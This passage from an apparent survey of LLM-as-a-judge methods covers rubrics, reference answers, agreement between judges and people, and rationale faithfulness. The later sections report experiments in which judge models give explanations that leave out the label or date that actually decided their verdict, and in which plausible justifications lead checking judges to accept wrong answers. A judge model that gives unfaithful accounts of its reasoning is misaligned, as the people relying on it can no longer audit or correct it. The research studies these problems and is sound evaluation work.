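Because the benefit of reasoning varies so much from item to item, Zhang and colleagues built a router, a small decision rule that switches reasoning on or off for each question and pair of answers. The basic version maximises the judge's expected accuracy while keeping the average number of tokens within a limit. Estimates of benefit and token use from one collection of questions may be wrong for another, so the full version optimises for the worst case among collections that differ moderately from the training data. In their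 experiments, the full version gave a better trade-off between accuracy and token use than the alternatives when the mix of questions changed.

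## Rubrics, reference answers and prescribed reasoning steps

Some judge prompts ask for a rationale and also specify how to judge. Designers call these prompts structured, a term that covers three different additions: a rubric to apply, a reference answer to compare against, and prescribed steps that fix the order of reasoning. For the jacket item, the steps could require the judge to solve the problem before looking at either answer.

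The jacket rubric, which put correctness above tone and length, gives even a capable judge new information, because the question doesn't show whether the human graders cared more about correctness or friendliness. The solution helps a judge that gets the arithmetic wrong but adds almost nothing for one that gets it right. The instruction changes only how the judge works and adds no facts about the jacket or the graders, but it may make the judge do a calculation it would have skipped.

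It also matters who writes the addition. Suppose a model writes a rubric T after seeing only the item X, and Y is the human label. T depends only on X and the model's random choices, so

P(Y | X, T) = P(Y | X).

A rubric that a model writes from the item alone adds no information about the label beyond what the item provides. It can still help by supplying some of the judge's reasoning in advance, as a rationale does, but the model that wrote it could only predict which standard the human graders applied.

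### Removing the rubric, the reference or both

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) removed components from a full prompt. They used BIGGEN-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks. Each task has its own hand-written criteria, with a description for each score from 1 to 5, and a reference answer that deserves a 5. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored each answer five times. The table shows how the average of the five scores correlated with human scores.

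| What the prompt contains | GPT-4o, rationale first | GPT-4o, score only | Llama 3.1 70B, rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference | 0.666 | 0.664 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.641 | 0.581 |
| Reference only | 0.591 | 0.570 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.422 | 0.346 |

The reference answer and the criteria both helped, and the criteria helped more. When GPT-4o wrote a rationale, removing the reference lowered the correlation by 0.028 and removing the criteria lowered it by 0.075. Removing both lowered it by 0.179, far more than the sum of the separate losses. The two probably overlap, because a reference answer illustrates much of what the criteria describe. Removing only the reference from a full prompt therefore understates how much it helps a judge that has no criteria. Adding the reference to a prompt with neither raised the correlation by 0.104.

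The table also helps explain why rationales had mixed effects in earlier experiments. Writing a rationale raised GPT-4o's correlation by 0.065 when the prompt had neither criteria nor a reference, but by only 0.002 when it had both. Rationales seem to be most useful when the judge has to work out for itself what a good answer would look like.

The criteria didn't need to be long. Describing only scores 1 and 5 gave correlations at least as high as describing all five.

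*RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from SAGE, reports a similar ablation on writing tasks in Chinese and English. The references were mostly texts by professional writers, and the team worked backwards from each text to an instruction that could have produced it. Thirty-six annotators with writing backgrounds rated model outputs from 1 to 5. The team then paired the outputs and counted how often the judge, GPT-5.2, preferred the same one as the annotators.

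| Agreement with annotators (%) | Filling a gap | Expanding an outline | Revising a draft | Writing from an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 88 | 88 | 90 | 92 |
| Without the rubric | 76 | 78 | 74 | 72 |
| Without the reference | 72 | 64 | 64 | 56 |

Here the reference mattered more than the rubric on every task. Every figure is a multiple of 2, so each task probably had only about 50 pairs, and the 4-point difference on gap-filling could be chance. The 36-point loss on writing from an instruction is far too large to be chance.

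The two experiments probably rank the components differently because their rubrics were not equally specific. Each BIGGEN-Bench rubric describes good and bad answers to one question, while *RAVEL* used one evaluation prompt for each kind of task. A general rubric for good writing leaves out much of what matters in a particular story, and the professional's version supplies some of it. Its effect was largest where the instruction was short and the judge had no outline or draft to work from.

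### Getting the judge to use the reference

A judge may not make good use of a reference in its prompt. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested 11 open-weight judges, from Mistral 7B to Qwen 2.5 72B, on five sets of answer pairs with human preferences. GPT-4o wrote the references. The table shows average accuracy, with every pair judged in both orders.

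| Prompt | Without a reference | With GPT-4o's reference |
|---|---|---|
| Basic comparison prompt from earlier work | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| Shi and colleagues' prompt | 73.7 | 79.1 |

The basic prompt includes the reference but gives little guidance on using it, and it gained only 1.7 points. The new prompt, which tells the judge to check facts against the reference and mark down content that goes beyond it, gained 5.4. Some of that gain may come from the second instruction acting as a rubric, because it favours concise answers regardless of what the reference contains.

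Judges that wrote their own reference answers reached 73.3, 0.7 points below the basic prompt with GPT-4o's reference answers. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges that first answered the question themselves became much better at spotting wrong answers when their own answer was right, but when it was wrong, they marked down correct answers for differing from it. If a judge wrongly believes the jacket costs $100, making it write that down first gives the mistake more weight.

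A judge may also overrule a reference that conflicts with its stored knowledge. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers in four question-answering datasets with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference they were given. An answer counted as correct if it matched that reference, and human annotators checked the pairings. On science questions with a randomly chosen wrong reference, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and it often rejected answers that plainly matched the reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

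A judge that ignores a false reference might agree more with people who know the right answer. But a judge can't tell a false reference from a true one that is newer than its training data, such as the name of a recently elected president. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggests that newer judges handle this better, although Lee and colleagues found that telling a judge to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

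### Prescribed steps and smaller units

*Rethinking LLM Judges* (ICLR 2026) compared free and prescribed reasoning on two datasets of human-graded solutions to competition mathematics problems, Putnam-AXIOM-Grading and IMO-GradingBench. Letting judges reason freely often made their scores less consistent and did not significantly change their agreement with the human grades. Reasoning within a prescribed structure restored the agreement and often raised it above that of judges that scored without reasoning. The pattern was strongest for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1.

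The most reliable strategy was comparative prompting, a simpler method in which the judge compares the student's solution with a reference solution in a single call. It ranked among the top three strategies on all five models and first on three. It consistently beat three multi-step pipelines: G-Eval, debate and Chain-of-Verification. In Chain-of-Verification, a model drafts a verdict, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the verdict.

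This fits the distinction between information and form. Comparative prompting points the judge to a correct solution, while the extra steps in the pipelines mostly make a model reprocess its own output.

*Mixture of Graders* (ICML 2026) tested 13 strategies on the same two datasets. Comparative prompting was the best on average, but in hindsight another strategy did better on 76% of problems. Luck alone would produce a higher figure, 92%, if all 13 strategies were equally good. Stronger evidence that the best strategy depends on the problem comes from a small model trained to choose a strategy based on the problem and its reference solution, which cut the mean squared error by up to 27.8% compared with the best fixed strategy.

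Extra grading steps may be worthwhile when they extract information from the reference solution. *RefGrader* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when grading in a single step, reliably flagged wrong proofs but assigned partial credit poorly. *RefGrader*'s multi-step workflows turn the reference solution into a problem-specific rubric, which could show how much each part of a proof is worth.

Designers can also divide the work into smaller pieces. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this with research agents, AI systems that search for information in many steps and write a report. The test labels record planted errors instead of human preferences. An editing model inserted one error into a research log or a report, and two annotators checked that the error was in the edited copy and not in the original. A judgment counted as correct if the judge scored the original strictly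 higher than the damaged copy.

In all 16 comparisons, judges scored 2.8 to 34.3 points higher when judging single steps or passages than when judging the whole log or report. Judging the whole text was still better for catching some errors that show only in context, such as a report drifting off topic. In practice, nobody knows in advance which step contains an error, so a judge has to check every step and may wrongly flag sound ones.

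The effects of rubrics varied more. The table shows the percentage of planted errors each judge detected when it checked single steps or passages.

| Judge | Research log, no rubric | Research log, rubric | Report, no rubric | Report, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 25.7 | 20.0 | 25.4 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34.3 | 21.4 | 37.6 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.4 | 55.7 | 34.8 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7 | 55.4 | 23.2 | 56.9 |

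The rubric helped every judge on reports, and it helped strong judges most. On research logs, it hurt the two Qwen models and made almost no difference to the others. *Time to REFLECT* suggests that scoring several qualities of a long log overloads weaker judges. Step-by-step reasoning increased the benefit of a rubric mainly for strong judges reading reports.

Part of the gain on reports may come from the scoring method. Tied scores counted as failures, and accuracies far below 50% suggest that ties were common. A rubric score is the average of several ratings, so it ties less often than a single overall rating, even if the judge assesses the report no better.

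The evidence for dividing the criteria, as distinct from dividing the text, is mixed. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer yes-no questions about whether a text followed its instructions. Agreement with expert annotators, measured by Kendall's tau (a rank correlation that compares items in pairs), was 0.167 when GPT-4o answered all the questions in one call and 0.464 when each question had its own call. In the single call, GPT-4o strongly favoured "yes". Mikhailov and colleagues also compared joint and separate calls.

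But RAND found that splitting criteria consistently did worse than simpler automatic grading methods. A single rubric reduced error the most, by 9 to 25 percentage points.

Huynh and colleagues also found that the same additions can help one judge and hurt another. On essays, adding examples and context to separate calls raised GPT-4o's tau for word choice from 0.452 to 0.554, but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.547 to 0.507.

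### How a clear rule can be the wrong rule

There is more than one way to fix an ambiguous rubric. Suppose the rubric for the jacket question includes "The answer should be complete", and five judges apply it to the answer "$96." Three pass it because it gives the price, and two fail it because it shows no working, so only four of the ten possible pairs of judges agree.

An editor notices the dispute and rewrites the clause as "An answer is complete only if it shows every step." All five judges now fail "$96.", so all ten pairs agree. But suppose the human graders had taken "complete" to mean "answers everything that was asked" and had passed it. The number of judges who agree with them has then dropped from three to zero. If the editor had chosen the graders' reading, all five judges would still have agreed with one another, and they would have matched the graders too, so the editor can't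 tell from the judges' verdicts which reading is right.

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, found a similar problem using real labels from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked whether AI-written answers and summaries contained claims that the sources didn't support. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged 160 of these texts. Without a rubric, it passed 80.6% of the texts labelled faithful and caught 88.1% of the unfaithful ones. With a rubric of ten checks written by Claude Opus 5.5, it caught 95.0% of the unfaithful texts but passed only 41.2% of the faithful ones.

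One check prohibited any inference beyond what the source directly supports. The rule was clear, but it failed more than half of the faithful answers, because answering a question from several passages usually requires some inference, which the annotators had accepted.

Requiring a text to pass every check compounded the checks' errors. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good texts, independently of one another, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of good texts pass. When Sonnet read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave an overall verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful texts.

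A stronger judge doesn't make up for a wrong standard. In another experiment, Asgari and colleagues planted errors in computer-security reports. Using hand-written checks, three Claude models of different sizes passed 96% to 100% of the correct reports, but using checks written by Opus, they passed at most 4%. Many of Opus's checks required things that weren't part of the task, such as advice on fixing the problems.

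Sometimes a rubric's main effect is to make all scores too low or too high. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) compared a strict grading policy with a liberal one that gave partial credit more freely, using instructors' scores on seven exam questions. The liberal policy reduced the average error for every model family. But the best ordering came from the strict policy, under which Gemini 3.1 Pro's total scores had the highest correlation with the instructors'.

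### Judges that agree with one another but not with people

Label-free clarification of a rubric is attractive because it needs no new human work. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether it brings judges closer to people. Their panel had five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The procedure had four steps:

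1. An editor model, also Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into small clauses. For the medical dataset, the existing criteria served as clauses.
2. Each judge applied every clause to a development set, a fifth of the data reserved for this purpose.
3. A program found the clauses on which pairs of judges disagreed most often, and selected at most five per rubric and never more than half.
4. The editor rewrote each selected clause after reading the disputed items and the judges' rationales. Where possible, it received examples that all five judges had passed or failed, to attach to the clause.

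Han and Kim used human labels only to evaluate the result. They also ran a control in which the editor rewrote the same number of clauses, chosen at random from those the program had not selected. This tested whether rewriting and adding examples to any clause would produce a gain.

The experiments used three datasets. For SummEval, the human reference was the average of the three experts' ratings. For USR, a set of Topical-Chat replies, it was the average of three annotators' ratings. For HealthBench, it was the physicians' majority verdict on whether a medical reply met a criterion. The table shows agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) and agreement between the panel's combined verdict and the human reference.

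| Dataset and measure | Original rubric | Disputed clauses rewritten | Random clauses rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, among judges | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 |
| SummEval, with people (Kendall's tau) | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench, among judges | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
| HealthBench, with people (macro-F1) | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| USR, among judges | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
| USR, with people (Spearman) | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

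On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses raised the judges' agreement with one another (alpha) by 0.069, with a 95% interval of 0.046 to 0.092. Alpha was also 0.074 higher than when random clauses were rewritten, so disagreement had identified clauses that the judges read differently. But agreement with the experts changed by −0.007, with an interval of −0.037 to 0.021, which rules out a large gain but not a small one.

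The other datasets showed no clear gain of either kind. On HealthBench, the procedure rewrote only 5 of 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the test items, so even a useful edit could have changed the overall figure only slightly. On all three datasets, rewriting the disputed clauses left the panel agreeing with people slightly less than rewriting random ones did, but each difference could be due to chance.

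A simple model shows how this can happen. Write judge j's score on an item as the human score plus s + eⱼ. Here s is an error that all the judges share on that item, and eⱼ is the judge's own error, independent of the others, with mean 0 and variance σ². When two judges' scores are subtracted, s cancels, so disagreement among the judges depends only on their own errors. The average score of five judges has an expected squared error of

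s² + σ²/5.

Clarifying a rubric clause makes the judges agree more by reducing σ², the variance of their independent errors. But averaging has already removed four fifths of σ², so the combined verdict can improve only slightly. If the new wording leads every judge to adopt a reading that people don't share, the variance of the judges' shared error, s², grows and can cancel the improvement.

Three of the five judges and the editor were Claude models, so the panel was weighted towards one provider. The editor also rewrote each clause only once. Other editors might predict people's readings better, but without labels their predictions would still be guesses.

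*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of LLM judges' shared view of quality people also hold. Five judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, and three human raters scored 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. If judges and people shared one view of quality and differed only by independent noise, a judge's scores would correlate with a person's at √(J × R), where J is the correlation between judges and R is the correlation between people. Dividing the actual correlation by this value estimates how closely the two groups' shared views match.

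| Quality rated | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person | Match between shared views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.67 |
| Task quality, with checkable requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.83 |

On linguistic acceptability, LLM judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but their consensus matched the people's at only 0.58. Adding more judges of the same kind would not raise that figure, because averaging removes only the errors that judges don't share. Judges matched people much more closely on tasks where the answer could be checked.

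Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) warn in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* that judges can agree because they rely on the same surface features. When they built rubrics from domain knowledge, agreement among judges rose by 22% in education and 27% in academic writing, but fell in subjective fields. They see this as a sign of more meaningful evaluation, which is plausible, but a shared mistake could also raise agreement. That possibility weakens the use of higher agreement as an argument for adding expert knowledge to rubrics.

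When judges receive useful information, they can agree more with both each other and people. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, giving judges references raised the average agreement between them from 76.6% to 81.4%, and their accuracy against human preferences rose too.

Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreement to find unclear clauses, then a few human labels or the annotators' original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. Asgari and colleagues showed Opus pass-or-fail labels for only 48 RAGTruth texts. Its revised checks passed 71.4% of the faithful texts in a separate test set, up from 42.9%, and caught almost as many unfaithful ones as before. When they then asked Opus to review the checks for ambiguity and gaps without labels, it removed exceptions it had learned from the annotators, and the share of faithful texts that passed fell to 46.4%.

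## Whether a convincing explanation shows that the verdict is right

Users often want a rationale even if it doesn't improve the verdict, because they use it to decide whether to trust the judge. A verdict with a good argument seems safer to trust than one without, but whether it is depends on what the rationale gets right. A rationale can be right about four different things, which are easy to confuse.

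### Four properties of a rationale

| Property | Meaning | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-support | The rationale supports the verdict that the judge gave | Hide the answers and the verdict, and ask a reader to infer the verdict |
| Human match | It gives the reasons that people gave | Compare it with reasons that people wrote for the same item |
| Real difference | It identifies something true that makes one answer better | Check its claims against the answers |
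| Faithfulness | It reports what caused the verdict | Change the suspected cause, keep the rest fixed, and see whether the verdict changes |

Suppose the prompt for the jacket item labels answer B "written by an expert", and the judge picks whichever answer carries that label. It returns: "A slips on the second percentage, while B applies both correctly. Verdict: B." This rationale has self-support, since anyone reading it would guess B, but it lacks the other three properties. People who chose A did so because the jacket costs $96, and people who chose B liked its tone, so neither group chose for the reason the rationale gives. The rationale is also wrong about A, which contains no slip. Finally, it doesn't mention the label, which decided the verdict, since moving it to A would have changed the judge's choice.

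The explanation "I chose B because an expert wrote it" would be faithful, but it gives a bad reason. "B is friendlier" would match what some visitors thought, but it would be unfaithful because the judge had followed the label.

### Rationales support wrong verdicts as well as right ones

PRIMEAPE allows a comparison between judges' reasons and people's, because its annotators explained each verdict in two or three sentences. To measure self-support, Mikhailov and colleagues showed readers 390 rationales from judges, in English, Norwegian and Urdu, but not the instructions or the answers. For each rationale, the readers said whether it supported A, B or a tie, or that they couldn't tell. As a control, they also read 75 rationales by human annotators, and correctly identified the annotator's verdict from 99% of them.

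When a judge's verdict differed from the annotator's, and so counted as wrong, the readers inferred the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from 2%. For most of the rest, they answered "can't tell". When the verdict was right, they inferred it from 85%.

A short calculation shows how little self-support reveals. Suppose a judge is right on 60% of items. Among the rationales that clearly support their verdicts, the share with a right verdict is

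0.60 × 0.847 / (0.60 × 0.847 + 0.40 × 0.866) = 0.595.

Seeing that the rationale supports the verdict therefore doesn't change the reader's confidence in the verdict. Checking rationales for self-contradiction wouldn't help much either, because the readers flagged only 1.8% of rationales for it.

In one of the benchmark's pairs, the judge gave a coherent rationale for a verdict that counts as an error. Both answers listed the selling points of an online survey tool. The annotator preferred A because it was richer and more detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose B because B kept to features that set one tool apart from its competitors, while A mixed in benefits of online software in general. This argument is reasonable, and another annotator might have accepted it. Each pair has only one annotator, so some of the verdicts counted as errors are probably defensible disagreements.

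Mikhailov and colleagues used an entailment model to infer the verdict that each rationale in the full set implies. An entailment model estimates the probability that one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. They used each rationale as the premise and tested three hypotheses: A is better, B is better, and the two are equally good. They took the most probable hypothesis as the implied verdict.

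The same model can estimate how well a judge's rationale matches a human annotator's. The judge's whole rationale is the premise, and each sentence of the annotator's rationale is a hypothesis. The average probability that the premise entails each hypothesis, on a scale from 0 to 100, measures how much of the human reasoning the judge covers. Coverage was 36 to 39 when the judge's verdict was right and 21 to 23 when it was wrong. In joint calls, rationales for wrong verdicts also contradicted the human reasoning more, with a contradiction score of 12.9, compared with 7.1 for right verdicts.

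Judges' rationales therefore seem to match human ones more closely when the verdict is correct, though part of the gap probably arises because annotators stated their own verdicts. They often included a sentence such as "Response A is the best overall", which a rationale for B can't imply. The low coverage for correct verdicts is also hard to interpret, because there is no figure for how well one person's reasons cover another's. No one checked the coverage scores against human judgments of whether two rationales share their reasoning.

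Mikhailov and colleagues did check the recovered verdicts, and the entailment model agreed with the readers on only 72% of the judges' rationales. The model labeled 79% of rationales for right verdicts as having self-support, compared with 70% for wrong ones, a gap that would make self-support a useful sign of correctness. But the model's mistakes created that gap, as the readers found self-support in 85% of rationales for right verdicts and 87% for wrong ones.

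The model's reliability also depended on the source of the rationale. It agreed with the readers on 95% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationales but only 54% of Qwen3-32B's, so a ranking of judges by this measure partly reflects how easily the model can read their rationales. In Yoruba, it chose A for all 13 human rationales that described B as best in every respect, and Mikhailov and colleagues excluded Yoruba.

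They also deleted every sentence that contained a word expressing preference or equality, to test whether the model was merely picking up phrases like "B is better". On wrong verdicts, the remaining text still implied the judge's verdict in 59% of cases and the correct one in 22.5%. But the deletion can leave too little text to infer a verdict from. In the survey-tool example, it removed Gemini's opening sentence, all three probabilities fell to about zero, and the program still had to pick the highest, which happened to be A.

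### Right verdicts with reasons that miss the error

To check whether a rationale identifies a real difference between two answers, researchers need to know what the difference is. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced the differences themselves. GPT-4o expanded correct answers to exam and trivia questions into short explanations, then wrote a flawed version of each with an invented fact, a reversed logical relation, a missing hedge or a missing condition. Seven judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the better answer and explained their choice in two to four sentences.

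Li and colleagues scored the rationales only where the verdict was correct, so that they didn't penalise a judge twice for the same mistake. They gave a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both answers and the type of error, and had it check whether the rationale identified the planted error. A rationale failed if it made only a general remark, such as "A is more accurate", or criticised something else.

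Of 700 rationales, 100 from each judge, the model passed 622 and failed 78. A human annotator reviewed all 78 failures and 42 of the passes, and overruled 10 of the failures and none of the passes. That left 68 failures, so about one in ten correct verdicts came with an explanation that missed the error. The annotator could see the model's decisions, which may have made agreement more likely.

A correct verdict with the wrong reason may be a lucky guess, since the judge has only two answers to choose from. To credit only verdicts with a supporting rationale, Li and colleagues multiplied each judge's accuracy by the share of its correct verdicts whose rationales passed. They tested this on 245 hard items that at least one of the seven judges had got wrong. The share that passed was 75% for GPT-4o-mini, not far below Claude Sonnet 4.5's 86%, but the combined rate was 20% for GPT-4o-mini and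 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Nearly all of that gap comes from accuracy. Judging by the figures, GPT-4o-mini chose the right answer on about 27% of these items, so even perfect rationales couldn't have raised its combined rate above that. Its rationale score has a 95% interval of 25% to 100%, which is what three passes out of four would produce. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83%, but their intervals also overlap widely. Li and colleagues therefore treat rationale quality as a rough signal, not a ranking. On the full benchmark, rationale quality correlated imperfectly with overall accuracy (0.75 across the seven judges).

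The evaluator in this experiment was told where the error was. Without such help, as in ordinary use, a model assessing an explanation may approve almost anything. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studied explanations that language models gave for denying requests. Three model judges rated whether the stated reasons were correct, and gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings were barely related to how faithful the explanations were. Their AUROC, the probability that a faithful explanation gets a higher rating than an unfaithful one, was 0.54 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

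At least one of these judges, Luna, did much better with a more specific question. When asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved, Luna gave ratings that separated valid from invalid explanations with an AUROC of 0.97.

### Changing a label to find the cause of a verdict

Nobody can establish faithfulness by reading a rationale, because the real cause of the verdict may not appear in it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, used an experiment instead. Their procedure has five steps:

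1. Fix the texts. In the main experiments, one language model wrote both summaries of a document, so that neither should be clearly better. Two annotators checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties.
2. Ask the judge for a verdict and an explanation without any labels.
3. Add labels and change nothing else. The origin labels attribute summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to a traditional summarising program. Another condition swaps these labels, and a placebo condition uses credible-looking badges that carry no information.
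4. Compare the verdicts. If the judge ignores the labels, it should choose each summary as often as before.
5. Where the verdict stayed the same, compare the explanations.

The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, much weaker than today's best. Each compared 1,000 pairs under three prompts. The direct prompt calls for a verdict and a brief explanation. The criteria prompt lists accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency for the judge to consider. The evidence-first prompt requires the judge to write notes with quotations on each criterion, score the summaries from those notes alone, and only then give a verdict.

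The table shows how often the judges preferred summary 1, averaged over the five models from the counts that Tapwal and colleagues report.

| Prompt | No labels | Origin labels | Swapped labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 51% | 92% | 86% | 76% |
| Criteria | 14% | 79% | 78% | 58% |
| Evidence first | 5% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

With the direct prompt, origin labels raised the share for summary 1 by 42 points. Placebo labels raised it by 25 points on average, although they pushed Qwen2.5 7B towards summary 2.

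The effect was larger with the criteria prompt, at 64 points for origin labels. Without labels, judges using this prompt called 76% of the pairs ties, much as the annotators had. With origin labels, they called only 14% ties. The list of criteria apparently gave the judges more ways to justify a preference without making them check whether it had any basis.

The evidence-first prompt almost removed the effect because judges using it called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties, with or without labels. Ties were correct for these pairs, but a judge that almost always calls a tie would also pass this test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the prompt picks a winner when one summary is better. In a related test, Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text. This moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the padded summary under the direct prompt, 9% to 14% under the criteria prompt, and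 at most 2% under the evidence-first prompt.

When the labels were swapped, the judges still mostly chose summary 1 under the direct and criteria prompts. A simple preference for text labelled as written by a language model would have moved their choices to summary 2, so it does not explain why adding labels changed the verdicts. When the two summaries were identical, the judges called about 98% of the pairs ties despite the labels. The labels seem to matter only when the summaries differ in wording.

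The evidence on explanations is weaker. When the labels changed but the verdict didn't, the average distance between the old and new explanations was 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Tapwal and colleagues read as substantial rewriting. They define the distance as (1 − c)/2, where c is the cosine similarity of the texts' vectors. Unrelated texts, with a similarity near 0, would score about 0.5. A score of 0.75 requires a similarity of −0.5, which is implausible for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. The reported figures may therefore not come from the stated formula.

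A more direct way to examine explanations is to count how often they mention the label. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels to pairs of answers, swapped the labels, and searched the judges' reasons for mentions of them. The six judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, each compared 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts. One set of labels dated the texts to 1950 or 2025.

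| Judge | Factual: shift towards "2025" | Factual: reasons that mention the date | Creative: shift towards "2025" | Creative: reasons that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |

A shift of 30 points means that swapping the dates changed GPT-4o's choice on at least 30 of the 100 factual pairs. None of its explanations mentioned the date, so the explanations for those pairs left out something that had decided the verdict. Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points on the creative texts, and its explanations never mentioned the date either. Labels that attributed the answers to a human, a language model or an unknown source had smaller effects, and the judges mentioned them in at most 2% of explanations.

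Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3 27B were the exceptions. The date appeared in 57% of Qwen3's explanations of factual pairs and 46% of Gemma's, but it still changed their verdicts, and it hardly ever appeared in their explanations of creative texts. An auditor reading explanations for signs of bias would have caught some of it in these two judges on the factual pairs, and almost none elsewhere.

Human reasons can be incomplete in the same way. *Judge AI* (2026) compared GPT's decisions in a legal case with those of human judges and students in earlier experiments. Sympathy for a party seemed to influence the human judges, but their written reasons didn't mention it. A model's explanation could match those human reasons perfectly and still be unfaithful.

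### Using an unfaithful rationale to check a verdict

A defender of rationales can reply that an auditor can check a judge's reasoning without knowing what caused the verdict. If a judge picks answer A and writes that 20% of $80 is $16, anyone can check the arithmetic, even if the judge picked A because of a label.

This reply is right about auditing a single verdict, where the auditor needs to be shown a real difference that is easier to check than to find, but it doesn't help with auditing the judge. Someone who wants to know whether a judge favours recent-looking texts has to learn what causes its verdicts, and a valid argument for each verdict could hide that preference.

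Experiments on AI advice give some evidence on the first use, although they test explanations of answers rather than of LLM judges' verdicts. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. They scored 48.5% when they saw only the model's prediction and 72.5% when they also saw its explanation. With the explanation, they agreed with 89.2% of correct predictions and recovered from 47.5% of wrong ones. These were the best results on both counts, but people still failed to recover from more than half of the model's errors.

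*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations did not help people judge answers to mathematics problems. It asked 19 undergraduates to decide whether a model's answers to competition-level problems were correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. With about 150 judgments in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance. These students could often solve the problems themselves, so the justification added little.

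Three model raters, answering without reasoning, improved from 55.0% to 84.8% on the same problems when they saw the justification. Part of that gain comes from item selection, because Zhu and colleagues deliberately included many problems that model raters got wrong without a justification. When the raters could reason before answering, they reached 85.0% without seeing any justification, so the justification seems to have replaced reasoning they could have done themselves.

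Justifications can also mislead a model that checks answers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that handle images as well as text. The judges rejected wrong answers 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points less often when a plausible explanation was attached. They accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers that they had called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation. With an empty explanation in the same format, they accepted 10%, so most of the effect came from the explanation's content.

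Better models don't necessarily write justifications that are easier to check. Zhu and colleagues scored justifications by how accurately model raters could use them to tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to cases that were easy and hard to judge from the answer alone. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to score lower, mainly because raters accepted more of their wrong answers. A training stage that teaches a model to write responses people prefer had a similar effect. After Tulu 3.1 8B went through this stage, raters' accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 71.7% to 60.2% for wrong answers that were hard to catch without a justification.

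Rewriting the justifications in a clearer style didn't reliably raise the score, and on school arithmetic it lowered the score for all three models tested. Adding information to the justifications did help. On mathematics, a rewriting model compared each justification with alternative solutions and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised the score by 0.024 to 0.083 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. This method didn't consistently raise the score on factual questions, where the alternatives may offer no way to tell which claim is true. For those questions, Zhu and colleagues had a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones in the text, which raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086.

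## Correcting a judge with reasons written by people

When all the judges share a misreading, correcting it takes information from people. That information is usually a label, because most datasets record only which answer a person preferred. Some datasets also record why, and several recent methods use those reasons to rewrite a judge's rubric or to train the judge.

### Two rules that fit the same labels

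Suppose a person labels the first two items in this table, and a judge has to work out their rule.

| Item | Answer A | Answer B | Human label | "Prefer the correct answer" | "Prefer the shorter answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the jacket | $96 | Long, friendly and wrong | A | A | A |
| Capital of Australia | Canberra | A paragraph explaining why it is Sydney | A | A | A |
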